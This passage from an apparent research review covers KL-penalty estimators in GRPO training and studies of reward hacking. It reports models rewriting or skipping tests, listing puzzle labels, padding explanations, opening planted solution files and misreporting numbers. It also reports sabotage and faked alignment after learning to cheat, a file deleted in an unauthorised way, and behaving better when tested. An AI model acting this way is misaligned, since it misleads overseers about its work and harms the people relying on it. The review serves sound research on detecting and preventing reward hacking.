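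The policy it leads to has a formula of its own. The exact penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of the reward, but with the forward KL the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference model passes 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal pass rate is 59%, compared with 45% under the exact penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, it is 95.5%, while the exact penalty leaves only about one response in 50 million rejected. The forward KL becomes very large if the policy almost stops producing something that the reference model often produces, so it preserves more of the rejected responses.

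This formula also multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so changing the direction of the KL divergence changes the optimal pass rate but not the hack share. This holds for a forward KL between distributions over whole responses. GRPO instead applies K3 token by token to text that the policy wrote, and Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between response distributions.

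The choice between the two directions hardly matters when the drift is small. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both divergences are 0.0050. In the earlier example with 0.9 and 0.1, they were 0.37 and 0.51.

Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with $\beta = 0.001$. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient achieved similar rewards at the same KL divergence, while K1 in the loss needed more divergence for the same reward. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using only the KL term. The models started far apart, and K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it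 faster.

### Four configurations compared

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per prompt, each limited to 1,024 tokens. The baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They used each batch for a single update, so the responses always came from the current policy.

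The training runs mostly matched the theory:

- **K1 in the loss** made training unstable for Llama at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and for Qwen at $\beta = 1$. Stable runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty.
- **K3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every $\beta$.
- **K3 in the loss** was stable despite its biased gradient, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy.
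- **K1 in the reward** was also stable, again with higher accuracy at smaller $\beta$.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, subjects absent from the training data. K1 in the reward did better on all of them. In relative terms, its accuracy for Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$ was on average 6% higher in mathematics and 19% higher in the sciences; for Llama, it was 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher in the sciences.

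The models differ in where the gain is largest, so it is hard to conclude that a correct gradient specifically helps a model generalise. The comparison also uses the same $\beta$ for both configurations, but they penalise different quantities, so it may not constrain them equally. Both did better with a smaller $\beta$, so part of the gap could arise because one penalty is effectively stronger. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at the same KL divergence. They found little difference, though only for training reward and a very small $\beta$.

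A further experiment supports the gradient explanation more directly. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so even K3 gives an unbiased gradient estimate. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. Using K3 in both places worked better than using it in the loss alone, and gave the best results of all configurations on the science questions. K1 in the reward remained best in mathematics. The researchers also measured the forward KL and the entropy of the trained policies, but they say neither explains the difference in performance.

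A KL penalty may not help even when its gradient is correct. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did better than every run with one ($\beta = 0.1$).

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Dr. GRPO with $\beta = 0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, the maximum number of updates old a response could be. Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test.

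All four configurations have biased gradients in asynchronous training, so a lack of bias cannot explain why the two good ones stayed stable. Both of those do, however, pull the policy back towards the reference model.

Moving K1 into the reward can cause a problem in standard GRPO because it magnifies small differences between rewards. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but four have a KL penalty of 0.01 and four have a penalty of 0.02. If the code subtracts the penalties before it standardises the rewards, the first four responses get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. Shah and colleagues' baseline avoids this.

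### DeepSeek's correction

K1 and K3 are unbiased only for tokens sampled from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, GRPO's tokens come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. In the three-token example, if $\pi_{\text{old}}$ still matched the reference model, K3 would average 0.70 instead of 0.26, because the older policy samples B four times as often. PyTorch's documentation warns of this problem in *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

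Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO's KL term lacks the probability ratio that would correct for sampling from the old policy. With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the corrected term is $\rho \times \text{K3}$. Their method, with properly weighted KL terms, reached 50.7% on the 2025 AIME by the end of training, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. The method also changes the clipping and regularly replaces the reference model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

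*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same corrected term in large-scale training. The ratio depends on the policy's parameters, so differentiating the product gives two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\, \text{K3}) = \rho\,\big[\text{K3} + (1-u)\big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \rho \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

The terms containing $u$ cancel, leaving the correct gradient for the token. On the first update, $\rho = 1$ for every token, so the correction doesn't change the value of the penalty, but differentiating $\rho$ still restores the part of the gradient that K3 in the loss otherwise omits.

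The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.0004, so $u = 1{,}000$. If the policy samples this token, K3 in the loss multiplies the token's gradient by $1 - u = -999$, which pushes its probability up very strongly. With the correction and $\rho = 1$, the factor is $\log 0.001 = -6.9$.

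The policy samples such a token only four times in 10,000, so the push is moderate on average but comes in rare, very large updates. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, these noisy updates accumulate, degrade the quality of later samples and make training unstable. The paper reports no test of the correction by itself. The corrected term is still a token-level penalty, so it ignores a token's effect on later divergence.

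The factor $u$ could become far larger if computed for a whole response. A log-ratio of −20, summed over many tokens, gives a $u$ of nearly 500 million. This may help explain why only K2 in the loss trained stably in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which applied the estimators to whole responses in models that do not write text strictly from left to right. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found token-level K3 stable in ordinary language models.

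### Later analyses and library settings

Later work has mostly confirmed the gradient analysis. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for K1, K2 and K3 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that K2's gradient also becomes biased when the responses come from an older policy, though usually less than K1's and K3's. The paper also describes K3+, which combines K3's value with K2's gradient.

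Training libraries now offer several of these fixes, but developers have to select them. In the veRL library, adding a plus sign to an estimator's name switches to K2's gradient, according to nano-verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and note that Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term.

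In TRL, another widely used library, the KL penalty is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, setting $\beta$ above zero adds a K3 penalty to the loss, and the correction from *DeepSeek-V3.2* is a separate option, also off by default. Two GRPO runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore apply different penalties.

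## How do trained models exploit verifiers?

Training can teach a policy to produce better solutions or to produce errors that the verifier accepts. The outcome depends largely on what the verifier leaves unchecked and whether the policy finds the gap. Researchers have documented policies exploiting verifiers for logic, code and explanations. In most of these cases, the training reward looked normal, and only a second, stricter check revealed the problem.

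### Logic: listing the labels

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tests models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every label is correct. It therefore also accepts "train 0 goes east", which repeats a label without explaining it.

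To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, leave their colours and other properties alone, and check the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

The test used 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved only if the model's answer still holds after the renaming.

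| Model | Hard puzzles solved (%) | Shortcuts, hard puzzles | Shortcuts, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the hard puzzles but would have passed the usual verifier on about 77% of them. It would have ranked far above GPT-5, which passed on about 50%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also found many more real solutions.

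Some shortcuts were written as general rules, but their conditions named individual cars. Helff and colleagues worry that training may favour hiding an exploit as well as using it. A simpler explanation is that the model was prompted for a rule and produced something in that format.

None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts despite RLVR. Comparing OLMo-3.1 with OLMo-3 32B gives stronger evidence. OLMo-3.1 had the same training except for a longer RLVR stage, and it took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 32B took none.

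The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renaming check. With the usual verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles moved together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The usual verifier's result is milder than reward hacking in the strict sense, because the score on renamed puzzles didn't fall.

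### Code: changing the test

In programming tasks, the policy can sometimes interfere with the checking. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a frontier reasoning model learned during training to make programs stop before the tests had run, or to have the tests skipped. The training code counted both as success. Such exploits earn reward on any task, so the policy doesn't need to understand the problem. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning, where a second model could detect it, although this monitoring becomes less reliable if training penalises the reasoning.

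In training on that scale, researchers rarely know the true reward of every response. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which they do. The policy must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for example using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. It can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test, so it can solve the problem, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The reward is 1 if the test passes after any edits. A hidden check compares the expression with the original problem.

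Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight off-the-shelf models in this environment with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, a step many developers use before reinforcement learning. That model occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, which is a common filter. But successful cheats also pass the test, so about 1.2% of the remaining solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats.

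After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning changed this within 100 steps for the most susceptible ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went from no cheating to rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In some models, correct solutions became rarer as cheating spread, which is reward hacking in the full sense. At the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective, cheats would make up the same share of accepted responses to each prompt as they did before reinforcement learning, so increases this large suggest that ordinary training ends far from that optimum.

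In another test, the fine-tuning set stayed at 2,000 examples while the share of cheats varied. Qwen2.5-3B's final cheating rate was about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. Llama3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in every case, but took longer to do so when fewer examples were cheats.

The fine-tuning examples may also have taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not fully explain the difference.

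Exploitable tasks are common outside such purpose-built environments. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for agents. The researchers hid the verifiers' code from three frontier models and asked them to pass each verifier without solving the task. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model separated the cheats from real solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 of the tasks by hand. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, the audit measures whether tasks can be exploited, not how often models would exploit them unprompted.

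*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how inclined models are to exploit natural shortcuts in multi-step tasks, such as skipping a verification step. Across 13 frontier models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, R1-Zero exploited shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

### Explanations: citing everything

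*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows that a policy can exploit a verifier without tampering with it when it writes explanations. In its experiment, a program allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authorisation. The policy must explain the decision by citing the features that mattered. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determine each decision. Their true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation cites).

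The true reward is the harmonic mean of an explanation's precision and recall. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those three has a precision and recall of 1, so its true reward is 1. An explanation that cites those three and five others still has a recall of 1, but its precision is 3/8, so its true reward is 0.55. One of the degraded verifiers checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so it gives both explanations the full reward.

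The researchers trained a policy against each verifier for 150 steps and then scored it on 96 new cases:

| Verifier used in training | That verifier's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy padded its explanations to an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in another. Its training reward rose while its true reward fell below the starting level. The verifier that checked only recall led to the same behaviour.

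The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because almost every response stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The small fall in true reward with this verifier is within the margin of error.

The language-model judge was a flawed verifier, but training with it went about as well as training with the exact verifier, apparently because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. In a test before training, the sufficiency verifier preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. These errors always favoured padding, which the policy could easily learn. Compared with the exact verifier, training with the sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by more than two standard errors in seven of the ten replication runs, but the size of the loss varied and the researchers could not explain why.

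### Models that hardly learned to cheat

Some attempts to produce reward hacking have largely failed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a verifier that accepts an exploit and a description with a hint from which a model could work it out. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to elicit cheating through reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The group varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

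In one run, the gap between the rewards from the exploitable verifier and the secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because it included many genuine attempts with bugs that a weak test had missed.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two were equally able to cheat, so the difference seems to be how readily they tried.

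This fits the results from Countdown-Code, where six of eight models never adopted an exploit available to all of them. The policy gradient reinforces only what the policy samples. If a model almost never tries to cheat, a faulty verifier may do little harm for a long time, but a few hundred bad examples in an earlier training stage can remove that protection. EleutherAI's negative result also covers only one model family and the amount of training the group could run.

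### What does learning to cheat do to a model elsewhere?

A policy that learns to exploit a verifier could learn a narrow trick, a habit of cheating on similar tasks, or something broader. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Such a model would adapt to a new grader, unlike one that has only learned to skip tests.

Cheating seems to carry over to similar tasks. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat in Countdown-Code also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks, for instance by copying expected values from the visible tests into their programs.

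In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat also behaved badly in tests unrelated to passing a verifier. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing possible exploits, then applied reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training that were vulnerable to those exploits. After learning to cheat, the model cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on their own project's code, in 12% of cases it tried to sabotage the code in ways that would make cheating harder to detect.

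Anthropic studied the subject again in August 2026 in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. The study again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Another experiment from 2026 suggests the opposite. Researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied exploitable coding environments. They used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents about exploits and no KL penalty. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS-120B frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both also cheated more than before in several environments they had not trained on. But their scores stayed close to zero on the six tests of misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues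 had used, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before the training too.

The researchers also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding a prompt, partway through training, that forbade cheating in the strongest terms. The model then had to disobey the prompt to earn the reward. Cheating dipped and then recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests did not change. The trained models also missed easy exploits in unfamiliar environments, often giving up after one attempt. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward.

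Several differences could explain the conflict. The synthetic documents may have taught Anthropic's model to associate cheating with bad character, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. The UK AI Security Institute's replication also used such documents and found some wider misalignment, but not consistently. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, so they are not immune. The negative result may also be due to too little training or too narrow a set of tasks, as its researchers acknowledge. On present evidence, training on exploitable tasks fairly dependably leads to cheating on similar ones, while broader misalignment depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

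A model can also start cheating without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

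### How often did frontier models cheat in late 2026?

It is difficult to measure how often models exploit verifiers because someone has to decide what counts as cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoid that judgement by planting an opportunity to cheat. They put the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder with a note indicating that agents should not explore it. Software records every access to those files, but it misses other kinds of cheating, so the recorded rate is a lower bound.

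With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt told agents not to read the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never did, while Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers can forbid cheating in general but don't know which exploits exist.

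Opening the files is not always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them.

Cheating rates also vary widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran four of the same models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78–100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 cheated most of the four on the planted files and least on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor measure of its general tendency to cheat.

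Cybersecurity tests from July 2026 also found high rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% when successes achieved by cheating are not counted. Explicit prohibitions and threats of failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

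The newest models do better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with figures InternetUA reports from the same test.

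| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. As the deleted file shows, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes careless or unauthorised ways of reaching a goal as well as exploits of a verifier, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the planted files.

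Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, measured cheating in an environment with a planted exploit, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of planted exploits, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan found that both models cheated at the same rate. Fable 5.2 also exploited real flaws in a task from an ordinary benchmark, and in some other runs it misreported the numbers its own code used.

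Anthropic's tests of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest the same problem. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a review of the model's internal activity found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. Anthropic reports little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how far cheating rates measured in tests apply to ordinary use.

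## When does training amplify a verifier's errors?

Some studies of imperfect verifiers suggest that verifier errors mainly slow training, and that when a trained policy gives wrong answers the verifier accepts, they are ones its starting model already gave. Others suggest that training makes such answers more common until they displace correct ones. The studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of verifier error. Random errors occur regardless of what the response contains, while systematic errors depend on something in the response, such as a keyword, that a policy can learn to produce.

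### Random errors mostly slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that makes random errors at fixed rates. They summarise its quality with Youden's index, the probability that it accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one:

$$J = (1 - \text{false-negative rate}) - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$ and a coin toss has $J = 0$. A verifier that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 20% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.7$.

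In large GRPO groups, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If the policy has one correct and one incorrect response, and $a$ is the probability of the correct one, small updates with learning rate $\eta$ change $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, a^2 (1-a)^2.$$

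Only $J$ can make this rate negative. Accuracy rises towards 1 if $J$ is positive, with verifier noise affecting only the speed, and falls towards 0 if $J$ is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly altered verdicts and no KL penalty. Accuracy on held-out problems was 12.8% before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy after training (%) |
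|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning. The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged has weaker support, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This is consistent with the formula, since at 13% accuracy $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with false negatives alone and 0.7 with false positives alone.

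A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them by replacing the reward $r$ with $(r - \text{false-positive rate})/J$. In the example with $J = 0.7$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29, so correct responses average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. Cai and colleagues (2025) used a correction to recover performance lost to noise. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes their correction as effectively a change in learning rate. That is because the baseline removes the constant, leaving only the division by $J$, and GRPO's standardisation would cancel even that. Noise did harm Cai and colleagues' uncorrected runs, however. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

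### How much noise can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. To add noise, they reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups. Late in training, the average reward on held-out problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that with noise in up to 20% of groups, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, because there were only 90 held-out problems and a few runs per setting.

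Reversing the verifier's verdicts on whole groups is a mild kind of noise. It turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so at 20% noise the average is $0.8A - 0.2A = 0.6A$, which has the same sign as $A$. Reversing verdicts on single responses scrambles the comparisons within a group. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments at 10% noise, the best held-out reward was 0.864 with single responses reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, compared with 0.900 without noise. They drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, so their results don't cover a verifier that makes the same mistake every time.

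Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of questions, although $J$ is 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

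*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for the first account from a real verifier's errors. It compares training on incomplete test suites with training on stricter ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. Li and colleagues add that the starting model seems to have already written the wrong programs that the trained policy produced.

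### Why do random rewards improve some models?

A reward assigned by coin toss has $J = 0$, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic improvement. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A model that improves under any reward will also appear to tolerate a bad verifier, so the reason random rewards helped matters for every study of verifier noise.

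Shao and colleagues suspected GRPO's clipping, which they thought favours behaviour that is already probable under the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It argues that more accurate models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers earn a reward by chance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead proposes that the training activates answers Qwen2.5-Math memorised during pretraining.

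Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorised answers cannot fully explain. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one saved slightly later, after some training on curated data. They trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses:

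| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also varied widely between runs. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

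In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In some runs, the accuracy of a later OLMo-2 checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training without questions or informative rewards can hardly have taught the model arithmetic, and Mao and colleagues conclude that it made the model's existing abilities easier to use.

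A study of noise therefore needs a run with random rewards for comparison. Rad and colleagues' run with random rewards ($J = 0$) gained only 0.6 points, so this effect doesn't explain their other results. An answer key meant to be wrong can also contain correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang, who built a noisy answer key from a model's own mistakes and found that 16.4% of the supposed mistakes were correct. Training entirely on wrong answers of this kind lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points.

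### Systematic errors can stall or reverse learning

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact verifier and adding one flaw to it at a time. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
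| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects responses with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo to insert repeated words that confused the language detector.

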